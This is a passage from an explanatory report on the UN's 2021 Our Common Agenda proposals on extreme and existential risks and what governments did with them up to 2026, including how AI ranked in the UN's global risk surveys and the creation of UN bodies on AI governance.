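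The Futures Lab was to bring all this work together. It could also help national and local governments that wanted to learn the same methods. In his speech that day, published as *Global Crisis Response ‘Too Little, Too Late’, Secretary-General Tells General Assembly*, Guterres added that the Lab would collect and analyse data. It would build on existing work, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s annual early warning exercise, which looks for unlikely but severe dangers to the world economy.

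Suppose a UN agency plans to help a government build housing on a coast. A normal appraisal might compare the cost with the number of families who need homes now. To assess future effects using the Lab's method, the agency would also consider the sea level that climate models predict for the end of the century, and it might then choose a site further inland.

Guterres did not set a budget, staff size or place in the Secretariat for the Lab. It could have become an office with its own researchers, or little more than a shared name for existing teams. The second option would have been quick and cheap to set up, but the teams would have had other duties and little time for original research on catastrophic risks.

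### The Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report

Our Common Agenda proposes, in paragraph 100, a report to member states every five years. The report would cover short-, medium- and long-term risks. It would draw on "the best thinkers and data" inside and outside the UN, with support from the Futures Lab and from existing exercises such as the IMF's.

Guterres wanted to link the report to the arrangements for governing each risk and to the action needed. A chapter on engineered diseases, for instance, might identify which organisation is responsible for them, what it lacks and what governments should do. But he added "as appropriate", and he did not ask governments to reply to the findings or set aside time in the Assembly to debate them, so they could receive the report without acting on it.

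Whoever wrote the proposed report on global risks would have had to decide which risks to include. In paragraph 98, Guterres called for an effort to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks better, although he thought governments should act before they had agreed on definitions. He compared this with the precautionary principle in environmental law, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. The report would be an obvious place to work on the definitions, but he did not assign that work to anyone. The definitions chosen would considerably affect how much space the report gave to a small chance of human extinction and how much to a nearly certain food shortage.

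### The Emergency Platform

The Emergency Platform was a plan to bring leaders and experts together quickly in a global crisis. Guterres argued in paragraph 99 that nobody knows which extreme event will come next, so new measures should work for any kind of crisis. His examples included a pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and scientific or technological developments that had gone wrong, but he did not name AI there.

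COVID-19 and economic crises were two reasons for the proposal. Guterres wrote in paragraph 77 that the world still had no "pre-negotiated ways to convene relevant actors" in a global economic crisis. In 2008, governments had improvised by raising the Group of 20, a forum of large economies, to the level of national leaders. In a pandemic, the Platform would add to the World Health Organization's (WHO) response, according to paragraph 69.

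Paragraph 101 lists a wide range of participants: leaders from member states and the UN system, country groupings, international financial institutions, regional bodies, civil society, companies, research bodies and other experts. Guterres left the criteria for starting and ending the Platform, its funding and the choice of participants to terms of reference still to be written. He also suggested regular exercises to find gaps, named contact points and a way to bring in extra staff.

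The Secretary-General wrote in *Our Common Agenda* that a crisis of sufficient scale would trigger the Platform "automatically", but he did not explain who would judge the scale. In March 2023, after governments had asked for more detail, the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) said that the Secretary-General would decide after consulting the President of the General Assembly, the President of the Security Council where appropriate, the national authorities or regional organisations concerned, and the agencies already responsible for that type of crisis.

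By then Guterres was using the term "complex global shock" for an event that severely disrupts the lives of a significant share of the world's population and has further effects in several sectors. He gave COVID-19 and the 2022 rise in the cost of living as examples. The Secretary-General would consider four factors in deciding whether to act:

- the severity of the crisis, such as the number of people harmed or the damage to the economy or the environment;
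- its reach across countries and regions;
- its complexity, and whether the response needs cooperation between many sectors;
- whether an existing arrangement could cope, or would benefit from extra political support.

None of the factors has a numerical threshold, such as a fixed number of deaths. "Automatically" therefore meant that the Secretary-General would decide when to start the Platform, without needing a fresh decision from the Assembly each time. This discretion avoids the problem that no single number would suit a cyberattack, a pandemic and a financial crash. However, a powerful government could press the Secretary-General to wait, whereas a fixed threshold would be hard to dispute once a crisis had reached it.

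Suppose a cyberattack disables payment systems on several continents. The Secretary-General consults the people on his list and finds that no single agency can deal with the effects on trade, food supplies and hospitals. He invites governments, central banks, software companies and aid organisations to take part. Specialists on loan from UN agencies, chosen from a list prepared in advance, draw up a strategy. The participants publicly commit money, staff or policy changes, while the responsible agencies continue their normal operations. The Secretary-General reports to the Assembly, and the Platform ends after a set period unless he extends it. Guterres wanted the participants to be accountable for their commitments, but proposed no penalty for breaking them.

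He insisted in both 2021 and 2023 that the Platform would not be a standing body. In the 2023 brief he called it "a set of protocols" and said it needed to be flexible because the right participants depend on the crisis. He also promised that it would not duplicate existing bodies and that each state would keep the main responsibility for people within its territory. Governments that feared a new centre of power in New York presumably found a temporary arrangement easier to accept. But a body that exists only during crises has no permanent staff to watch for the next one.

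### An envoy and a declaration for future generations

In paragraph 58, Guterres proposed a Special Envoy for the people expected to be born over the coming century, building on a 2013 proposal from his predecessor, Ban Ki-moon. The Envoy would represent these people within the UN system and to member states, support long-term planning and guide the early work on the Futures Lab. One of the first tasks would be to explore with governments how they might use the Trusteeship Council. Others had proposed an ombudsperson or a commission of "Global Guardians", and Guterres wanted the Envoy to help test whether such options were practical.

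Guterres did not propose giving the Envoy power to delay or veto decisions, so the Envoy would have influence only through persuasion. Future people cannot instruct their representative or complain about a poor one, so the Envoy would have to judge what they would want. A later United Nations brief on future generations made the task a little clearer by describing the aim as meeting present needs while preserving the ability of future generations to enjoy all human rights.

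In paragraph 59, Guterres proposed a Declaration on Future Generations, to be agreed by governments. He suggested building on UNESCO's 1997 declaration to specify what living people owe to later generations. He also wanted a mechanism for countries to share good practice and monitor how well their institutions dealt with long-term problems. The mechanism was the more important part, since he had complained in paragraph 53 that earlier statements of principle had not necessarily led to meaningful steps.

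### The Trusteeship Council and the Charter

The Trusteeship Council is one of the UN's principal organs, alongside the General Assembly and the Security Council. It supervised territories, mostly former colonies, that other states administered until the inhabitants gained self-government or independence. It suspended its work in 1994, after the last of these territories, Palau, became independent.

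Earlier secretaries-general, commissions and some member states had suggested that the Trusteeship Council look after the global commons, resources such as the high seas and the atmosphere that no state owns. In paragraph 125, Guterres extended the idea to future generations, inviting governments to consider making the Council a forum that would act on behalf of "succeeding generations" and advise on the commons, on global public goods and on "managing global public risks". Global public goods, such as the control of infectious disease, benefit everyone, but no state can secure them alone.

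Guterres seems to have had two slightly different bodies in mind. In paragraph 125 he wrote of a "multi-stakeholder body", which would normally include companies, researchers and civil society. In his speech the same day, he called for an intergovernmental body that would think beyond immediate geopolitics. The first would probably bring in more people who study the long term, and the second would have a better chance of getting governments to commit.

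Either version conflicts with the Charter, which gives the Trusteeship Council only the task of supervising trust territories and defines its members by their relation to those territories. No trust territories remain, so only the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) still qualify for a seat. Very few people would think that these five governments alone should represent future generations.

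In paragraph 125, Guterres did not mention amending the UN Charter. *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council*, by one of his supporters, the Parliament of the World's Religions, calls for amendments that would make the Council a trustee for future generations. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly's members must adopt an amendment and two thirds of all UN members must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any of the five could block the change. Governments have amended the Charter only a few times, and the last amendment took effect in 1973.

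Another route is a conference to review the whole Charter under Article 109. A conference was due in 1955, but governments have never held one, according to the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026), which argues that the earlier failures should not discourage new attempts. A conference would at least let governments trade one change for another, but any amendment it recommended would still need the consent of the five permanent members.

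Supporters also wanted different things from the Council. SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons* describes a trustee of the climate, the environment and public goods such as access to digital technology. These duties would include many current problems and might leave the Council little time to consider the next century.

The Assembly could avoid the Charter problem by creating a subsidiary organ with the same advisory task. This body would not be a principal organ of the UN, but the Council that Guterres proposed could only have given advice, so the difference would mainly be in prestige.

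### The Advisory Board and the Summit of the Future

The High-level Advisory Board and the Summit of the Future were ways to get decisions on the other proposals. Under paragraph 102, former heads of state or government would lead the Board. Its main task would be to identify the global public goods and other shared concerns that most needed better governance, and to suggest how to improve it. It could also consider the Emergency Platform and the new role for the Trusteeship Council.

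Governments would then meet at the Summit, which Guterres hoped to hold in September 2023, when many national leaders would be in New York for the Assembly. Paragraph 103 lists seven possible subjects, including "major risks" (with agreement on the Emergency Platform), succeeding generations (with a possible declaration), peace, digital technology and outer space. A summit gives negotiators a deadline and brings in leaders who can settle disputes, but with seven subjects they would probably have limited time for extreme risks.

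### What Guterres could do without governments

In his speech, Guterres said that the UN system would take some proposals forward, while others needed decisions by member states. His wording roughly followed this division. He "intended" to appoint the Envoy and create the Lab, but only "hoped" that governments would consider a declaration. The table shows who had to act on each proposal.

| Proposal | Main paragraphs | Who had to act |
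|---|---|---|
| Futures Lab | 56, 115 | The Secretary-General, within existing funds or with donations |
| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | 100 | The Secretary-General could have it written; governments would decide whether to use it |
| Emergency Platform | 101 | The Secretary-General and governments together |
| Special Envoy | 58, 115 | The Secretary-General, though new posts in the regular budget need the Assembly |
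| Declaration on Future Generations | 59 | Governments |
| Trusteeship Council | 125 | Governments, probably by amending the Charter |
| High-level Advisory Board | 102 | The Secretary-General |
| Summit of the Future | 103 | Governments |

The Emergency Platform is the hardest of the proposals to classify, because the Secretary-General can already invite people to discuss a crisis. In April 2022, Guterres set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, with six heads of state and government as its champions. The General Assembly welcomed the group in a resolution the following month.

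In the United Nations' 2023 brief, Guterres asked the Assembly for standing authority to convene the Platform. He also wanted the Assembly to request that all participating multilateral bodies cooperate with him and report to him on their share of the response. Organisations such as the IMF and WHO answer to their own governing bodies rather than the Secretary-General, and would have continued to do so under his plan. The Assembly's consent would therefore have given him a clearer claim on their help, but no command over them. It would also have allowed the UN to agree procedures before a crisis, when there is more time to debate them.

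A shortage of money could limit even the proposals that Guterres could start himself. In paragraph 124, he wrote that the causes of the UN's recent financial crisis were not fully resolved and that governments paid at unpredictable times. IISD quoted the Assembly's president, Volkan Bozkir, as saying when he introduced Guterres's speech that "the best laid plans are mere paper unless they are sufficiently resourced."

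### From study to response

The proposals divide the work sensibly. The Futures Lab would study risks, and its findings would go into the report to governments. A new Trusteeship Council could discuss how to respond to the dangers in that report, with the Envoy arguing for future generations. If a crisis still occurred, the Platform would organise the response. In paragraph 89, on peace and security, Guterres expected his proposals on future generations and major risks to help identify new threats of war as well.

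The proposals are weakest at connecting warnings to action. If the risk report described a new danger that could kill millions of people within a few years, governments would receive the warning and the Council, if it existed, could give advice. But the Platform, the one proposal designed to bring together the people with money and authority, would operate only in a crisis, and Guterres provided no way for the report to activate it or to require a meeting of leaders.

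The five-year interval is easier to defend for slow changes such as global warming, because researchers need time to review the evidence. Governments would probably also pay more attention to an occasional major report than to another annual one, and Guterres wanted the UN to produce fewer reports each year (paragraph 117). But a fast-moving technology or a new disease could change completely between editions. If the UN had published a first report in mid-2019, the next would have come in 2024, more than four years after the first cases of COVID-19.

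The Lab could have filled some of the gap. In his speech, Guterres said that it would issue "regular reports" on megatrends and catastrophic risks. He did not say how often, and he did not mention a special edition for urgent dangers. However, paragraph 56 refers readers to chapter IV for this reporting, and the only regular risk report there is the five-yearly one, so he may have meant that one.

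More frequent warnings might not have helped much in 2020. Guterres himself wrote in paragraph 64 of the failure to "heed the warnings" of a possible pandemic. If governments had the information and did not act on it, they needed money for preparation and somebody with the authority to ask what they had done. A report every five years could still help with both, because many weaknesses, such as a shortage of laboratories or trained staff, last much longer than that.

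A more basic limit of responding after a shock is that an existential catastrophe may leave nobody to help or no way to recover. In a pandemic or a financial crash, by contrast, faster cooperation can save many lives even after the damage has begun. The definition in the 2023 brief makes the problem worse, because it describes an event that already has severe consequences for a large part of humanity. The Secretary-General could perhaps stretch it to cover an asteroid on a known course towards Earth, but it fits poorly with a danger that people must stop before it causes any harm.

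Guterres did not think responding to shocks was enough. He called prevention "a central question" in paragraph 97, and in the 2023 brief he argued that the best way to reduce the harm from shocks was to carry out existing agreements on development, disasters and climate change. The Quaker UN Office (2023), speaking to governments that March, supported the Platform but thought the brief kept emergency response too separate from peacebuilding, and that a response to a global shock should also help build peace.

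In paragraph 99, Guterres wrote that preparing for large crises required stronger legal frameworks and proper financing of prevention. He said other parts of *Our Common Agenda* dealt with many of these needs, and for climate change and disease they did include measures to reduce the danger itself. For extreme risks in general, he then proposed two measures, the five-yearly report and the Platform.

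## 2022 to 2026: what governments did with the proposals

By October 2026, Guterres had carried out, in some form, most of the proposals within his own power. The UN had a Futures Lab and had published two global risk reports, and the High-level Advisory Board had finished its work. Governments had held the Summit of the Future and adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. But they had not given Guterres the standing authority he wanted for the Emergency Platform or given the Trusteeship Council a new task.

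### From consultations to a summit

In November 2021, the General Assembly welcomed *Our Common Agenda* as a basis for further discussion. Welcoming the report showed more support than taking note of it, but committed governments to none of the proposals. The Assembly's president held five thematic consultations in February and March 2022. That September, governments settled the arrangements for the Summit of the Future in resolution 76/307. They scheduled it for September 2024, a year later than Guterres had hoped.

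The High-level Advisory Board, led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven, published *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* in April 2023. Its recommendations covered six areas, from finance to digital technology, and the last was the governance of current and emerging risks that cross borders. Extreme risks were only part of that area in a report that, like *Our Common Agenda*, dealt with most of what the UN does.

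Guterres had published policy briefs on future generations and the Emergency Platform the month before. In the first, he repeated his proposals for an envoy and a declaration, and suggested a dedicated forum of governments, such as a commission. The Assembly can create a commission by resolution, so this was much easier to grant than a new role for the Trusteeship Council, which would probably have required amending the Charter.

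### The Pact for the Future

The Summit opened on 22 September 2024. According to Digital Watch's *(Plenary segment & Closing) Summit of the Future*, governments adopted the Pact for the Future, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. The Compact and the Declaration are annexes to the Pact. All three are part of an Assembly resolution, so they are recommendations, not a treaty.

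Russia tried to amend the Pact on the day it was adopted, complaining that the negotiations had lacked transparency and that the text conflicted with the UN principles of sovereignty and the equality of states. Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the amendment. Congo opposed it for the African Group, with support from Mexico and Cameroon, and 143 countries voted against Russia, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024).

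The size of the majority matters because a broad defence of sovereignty could have appealed to many governments beyond Russia's usual allies. The African Group's opposition made it hard for Russia to claim that it spoke for the developing world. But the vote followed months of bargaining in which governments had removed or softened much of what they disliked. It shows that they wanted to keep the compromise, and is weak evidence of what they thought of Guterres's original ideas.

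Governments bargained over the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) until shortly before they adopted it. A draft of 13 September contained 58 numbered actions, and the version adopted nine days later has 56.

The Pact says near its start that governments face "rising catastrophic and existential risks", many caused by human choices. Their 2020 declaration contained no such language and asked only that countries be prepared. The passage in the Pact does not mention AI, however, and the phrase could easily refer to climate change and nuclear war.

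The table shows the state of each proposal.

| Proposal of 2021 | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Summit of the Future | Governments held it in September 2024 |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Governments adopted it at the Summit |
| High-level Advisory Board | It reported in April 2023 |
| Futures Lab | It exists, and wrote the scenarios in the first risk report |
| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | The UN has published two editions, based on opinion surveys |
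| Emergency Platform | Governments agreed only to consider approaches within existing powers |
| Special Envoy | Governments noted the idea but did not create the post |
| Trusteeship Council | It has no new role, and the Charter is unchanged |

### Future generations

In the Declaration on Future Generations, governments promised to take more account of the long-term effects of their decisions and to make better use of science, data and foresight. Guterres had also wanted a way to monitor how well they did this. Governments agreed to hold a high-level Assembly meeting on the subject in the session that begins in September 2028, and asked the Secretary-General to report to that meeting. This gives them a deadline, but a single meeting after four years is light supervision.

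Governments did not set up the commission that Guterres had suggested in 2023. They only noted his proposal for a Special Envoy, which is a neutral response. The Secretary-General could always appoint an envoy without their approval, but governments would have had more reason to listen to one they had asked for. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will probably decide how much of this work continues.

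The Assembly began following up the Pact in 2025. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2025) reported that the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, convened an informal dialogue that March, the first of three main meetings on carrying out the Pact. Delegates had to divide their attention between future generations and the rest of the agenda, which covered sustainable development, peace and security, science and technology, youth and global governance.

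### The Emergency Platform

In 2021, Guterres said that a large enough crisis would trigger the Platform "automatically". The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* also described it as convening automatically. In a brief published just before the Summit, the Stimson Center (2024) thought the Platform would be innovative because the Secretary-General would direct it, release existing resources and divide the work among a wider group than governments and UN agencies.

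Those features would help in a fast-moving crisis, but a government might object to them. A UN official would decide that an emergency existed, perhaps while the country at its centre was still denying it. Companies and charities would then receive tasks that governments normally assign. Humanitarian agencies also had reason to worry, because they already coordinate the response to many disasters and could lose influence to a second system run from the Secretary-General's office.

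Guterres had tried to answer these concerns in his 2023 brief by promising consultation and ruling out a permanent body. But he still asked for standing authority to convene the Platform, with the final decision left to the Secretary-General.

In Action 54 of the Pact, governments agreed to strengthen the response to complex global shocks, but they did not grant the request. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, a page that tracks progress on the first part of that commitment, reproduces its text. The Secretary-General is to "consider approaches" "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". The approaches must not duplicate the work of the UN's main organs or of agencies that already respond to emergencies, and must fully respect the UN's existing coordination of humanitarian aid.

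The passage does not mention an Emergency Platform or any trigger. Each of its conditions addresses a likely objection. The phrase "existing authorities" rules out a new power for the Secretary-General, the consultation requirement gives governments a say, and the words on duplication protect the agencies. Guterres can still invite people to discuss a crisis, as he did over food and energy in 2022, but he did not gain the advance permission that would have distinguished the Platform from such ad hoc responses.

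His office continued the work under these limits. According to the United Nations, the office had set up an internal task team by April 2025 and by June had written a short paper with a list of existing mechanisms, definitions of the main concepts and a plan for involving governments. Consultations were due in the last quarter of 2025. Guterres separately promised to finish standard operating procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025, which left at most three months to consult governments and use their views.

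Staff procedures can save time in an emergency because people know whom to call and who leads. But governments and outside organisations would not have promised in advance to take part.

### The Futures Lab and the first Global Risk Report

The UN published the first Global Risk Report in July 2025, using answers it had collected the year before. In it, the United Nations (2024) credited the concept to *Our Common Agenda*. The UN Futures Lab, which also calls itself the "Global Hub", wrote four scenarios of the world up to 2050 for the report. This was quite close to the role Guterres had planned for the Lab.

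Guterres originally wanted the report to draw on "the best thinkers and data", but its rankings come from a survey of what people think. The United Nations acknowledged that technical assessments are important but argued that perceptions determine which risks governments and institutions act on. That is a reasonable case for running a survey, but it doesn't make the results a good guide to the size of a danger, particularly one that has never happened.

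Experts helped choose the subjects. Staff reviewed more than 40 existing risk reports and listed over 100 risks. Researchers at the Pardee Center in Denver then estimated how likely each risk was to occur by 2050 and how much harm it would do. UN officials reviewed the shortlist, and a committee of Guterres's senior managers approved the final 28. However, the main rankings use the survey answers rather than the researchers' estimates.

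The survey ran online from February to May 2024. The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. Most of those it removed were less than about half complete. Officials answered for 83 of the 193 member states. Risk experts and academics supplied 436 responses, civil society organisations 387, companies 106 and UN staff 86. The respondents were not a random sample of the world's people or of its experts. Almost half were from Europe and North America, and only 8 per cent were from Eastern and South-Eastern Asia.

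Respondents rated the likelihood of each risk by 2050 and its severity, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. Respondents also estimated when each risk would significantly harm a large part of humanity, with options from "currently occurring" to "after 2050". Each respondent then received five risks at random and rated how well multilateral institutions could identify them, reduce their likelihood and limit the damage.

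### How AI ranked

"AI and frontier technologies" came 17th of the 28 risks for importance, with a score of 31.0. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2, and an event in space, such as a solar storm or an asteroid impact, came last with 23.4. Scores in the middle of the ranking were close. Large-scale war, in tenth place, scored only 1.6 points more than AI, so a small change in opinion could move AI up or down by several places.

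About 42 per cent of respondents expected AI to do significant harm within one to seven years, a larger share than for any other risk. New pandemics followed with 41 per cent and cybersecurity failures with 38. IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* put this finding in its headline, which a reader could easily misread as saying that respondents thought AI was the most serious danger of those years. Each person could give only one answer for each risk, and many said that other risks were already happening, including 84 per cent for false information, so those answers did not count towards the one-to-seven-year share.

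The preparedness scores are more useful for policy. Institutions scored 4.1 out of 7 for AI, the eighth lowest of the 28 risks. AI was close to the average for all risks on reducing the danger and limiting the damage. Identification was AI's highest score, at 4.2, but it fell furthest short of the average, which was 4.7. Since each person rated only five risks, about 200 people at most judged preparedness for AI, and small differences in these scores mean little.

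The report named AI as one of 11 "Global Vulnerabilities", meaning risks that combine high importance with weak preparation. AI was included because preparedness for it was low. Weapons of mass destruction ranked one place higher than AI for importance but were not included.

Responses differed greatly between regions. AI was among the ten most important risks only for respondents in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia.

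### Which AI risks respondents had in mind

The UN defined the AI risk as intended or unintended harm to societies and ecosystems from progress in AI and related technologies. It gave inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples and said the effects were not limited to these. A respondent who feared a superintelligent system could therefore count that fear, but nothing in the definition would have suggested it to someone who had not already thought of it.

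The rankings therefore do not measure how many people were worried about losing control of advanced AI. A teacher who expected AI to widen inequality and a researcher who expected it to cause human extinction could have given the same rating. The category also included "frontier technologies" without listing them. The survey had separate questions on false information and on the concentration of power in technology companies, both of which overlap with AI.

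The report defines a global risk as an event or condition that would significantly harm a large portion of humanity and the planet. This definition does not distinguish between a disaster from which people can recover and one that ends humanity's prospects, so the report left undone the work on definitions that Guterres had called for in 2021. The severity scale does not make the distinction either. It ends at 7, "extremely severe impact", and a respondent would probably have given that score to both a terrible war and human extinction.

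AI appears in the four scenarios mainly as a useful tool. In the worst one, countries with satellite data and AI can protect their people from environmental damage while others cannot. In the best, governments settle a global cybersecurity crisis within hours and then cooperate on AI, which people use safely across regions and industries. The Lab did not write a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system.

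At the end of the report, Guterres promised to set up a team on false information, finish the procedures for global shocks and publish a second report by December 2026. None of these promises was specifically about AI, although more respondents had chosen the one-to-seven-year option for AI than for any other risk.

### The second report

The UN published the second edition on 15 September 2026, ahead of the deadline and 14 months after the first. Guterres had originally proposed a gap of five years.

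About 1,300 people from 155 countries answered the new survey between 19 February and 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). Among its main findings, the United Nations listed that concerns about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, "rose sharply". allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* reported that AI-related risks had entered the top ten in Europe and North America, the region that supplied almost half of the answers in 2024.

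Respondents again considered multilateral institutions least prepared for technological risks. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness, compared with 21st in the first report. Cybersecurity failures and geoengineering disasters ranked lower.

War attracted most of the headlines. It rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon people expected harm, and 36 per cent of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect much of humanity within a year. Biological risks and new pandemics fell the most in importance. There is no obvious reason to think that a pandemic had become much less likely since 2024, and the UN mentioned that six years had passed since COVID-19. The change fits Ord's March 2020 warning about fading memories of disaster.

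The same problem applies to AI in the other direction. People may be more worried because the systems have become more dangerous, because the news mentions them more often, or both, and a survey cannot separate these causes. The UN presented the rankings as measures of perception, but a government deciding how much to spend on each danger also needs other evidence.

### A study of existential risk from the disaster-risk office

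In 2023, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction published a thematic study specifically about existential risk, *Existential Risk and Rapid Technological Change*. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva organisation that works with the UN on extreme risks, wrote it as a contribution to the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, a 2015 agreement in which governments set goals for reducing the harm from disasters.

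The study had a different origin from Guterres's proposals. Governments had already planned the Sendai review, and an organisation with an interest in the long term used it to raise existential risk with disaster officials. The subject suits them better than it suits most parts of the UN, because the Sendai Framework prioritises preventing disasters and covers technological hazards as well as natural ones. But the study was only advisory, so governments could complete the review without adopting its recommendations.

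### Separate bodies for AI

The UN paid much more attention to AI after 2022, mainly through new bodies that deal only with AI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the technology familiar to governments, and the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. That October, Guterres set up the advisory body he had first proposed in his 2020 road map.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, which the advisory body published in September 2024, found hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles on AI but no comprehensive global framework. Natorski adds that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant international work. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and governments agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same month.

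Guterres proposed the Compact in the passages of *Our Common Agenda* on digital technology, where he also asked for regulation of AI in line with shared values. The Compact, the panel and the dialogue can therefore all be traced partly to the 2021 report, though not to its proposals on extreme risks. The Futures Lab, the risk report and the Emergency Platform followed a separate path, and the advisory body originated in the earlier road map.

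Governments wrote about AI in the Pact largely as an opportunity. In a passage Natorski quotes, they said that digital and emerging technologies, including AI, offered "huge potential for progress". He finds the Pact's mixture of optimism and caution in many international texts. At the AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023, governments had gone further and warned that general-purpose AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. Some governments were willing to sign stronger warnings at a smaller meeting specifically about safety, but such wording was harder to agree on at the UN because it had to satisfy 193 members, many of them mainly interested in development.

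The Assembly settled the terms of the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the meetings in New York the following month. Guterres announced that the panel would have 40 members and give independent advice on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The dialogue's first meeting covered social, economic and scientific questions but not military ones. Delegates spoke of new medicines and energy sources and warned about misinformation and threats to human rights.

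The Security Council had discussed the military side the day before, with briefings from Guterres and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned that people could lose control of AI. "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm," Guterres said. But according to Klare, he asked for legal reviews, human accountability and safeguards against misuse in military AI, much as in the older talks on autonomous weapons. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said his government would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

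This objection was again about who has authority, and it came from a country where several leading AI companies are based. The panel only gives advice, so it can work without American approval, but any later attempt to turn that advice into binding limits would be much weaker without the United States.

The first results came in July 2026. On 1 July, UN experts launched a study of AI. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* (2026) described it as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. The first full session of the dialogue was due in Geneva that month, with another to follow in 2027.

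For AI, this arrangement is closer to what Guterres had wanted from his global risk report than the report itself is. Scientists assess the evidence, and governments meet to discuss it. Survey respondents in 2024 rated institutions worse at identifying the dangers of AI than at identifying most other risks, and the arrangement also addresses that weakness. However, it has no counterpart to the Emergency Platform, and the Assembly limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military uses.

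Governments therefore still deal with military AI in the weapons talks and the Security Council, which received another briefing on AI in September 2026. The Council can hold such meetings whenever its members agree, without any of the bodies proposed in 2021.
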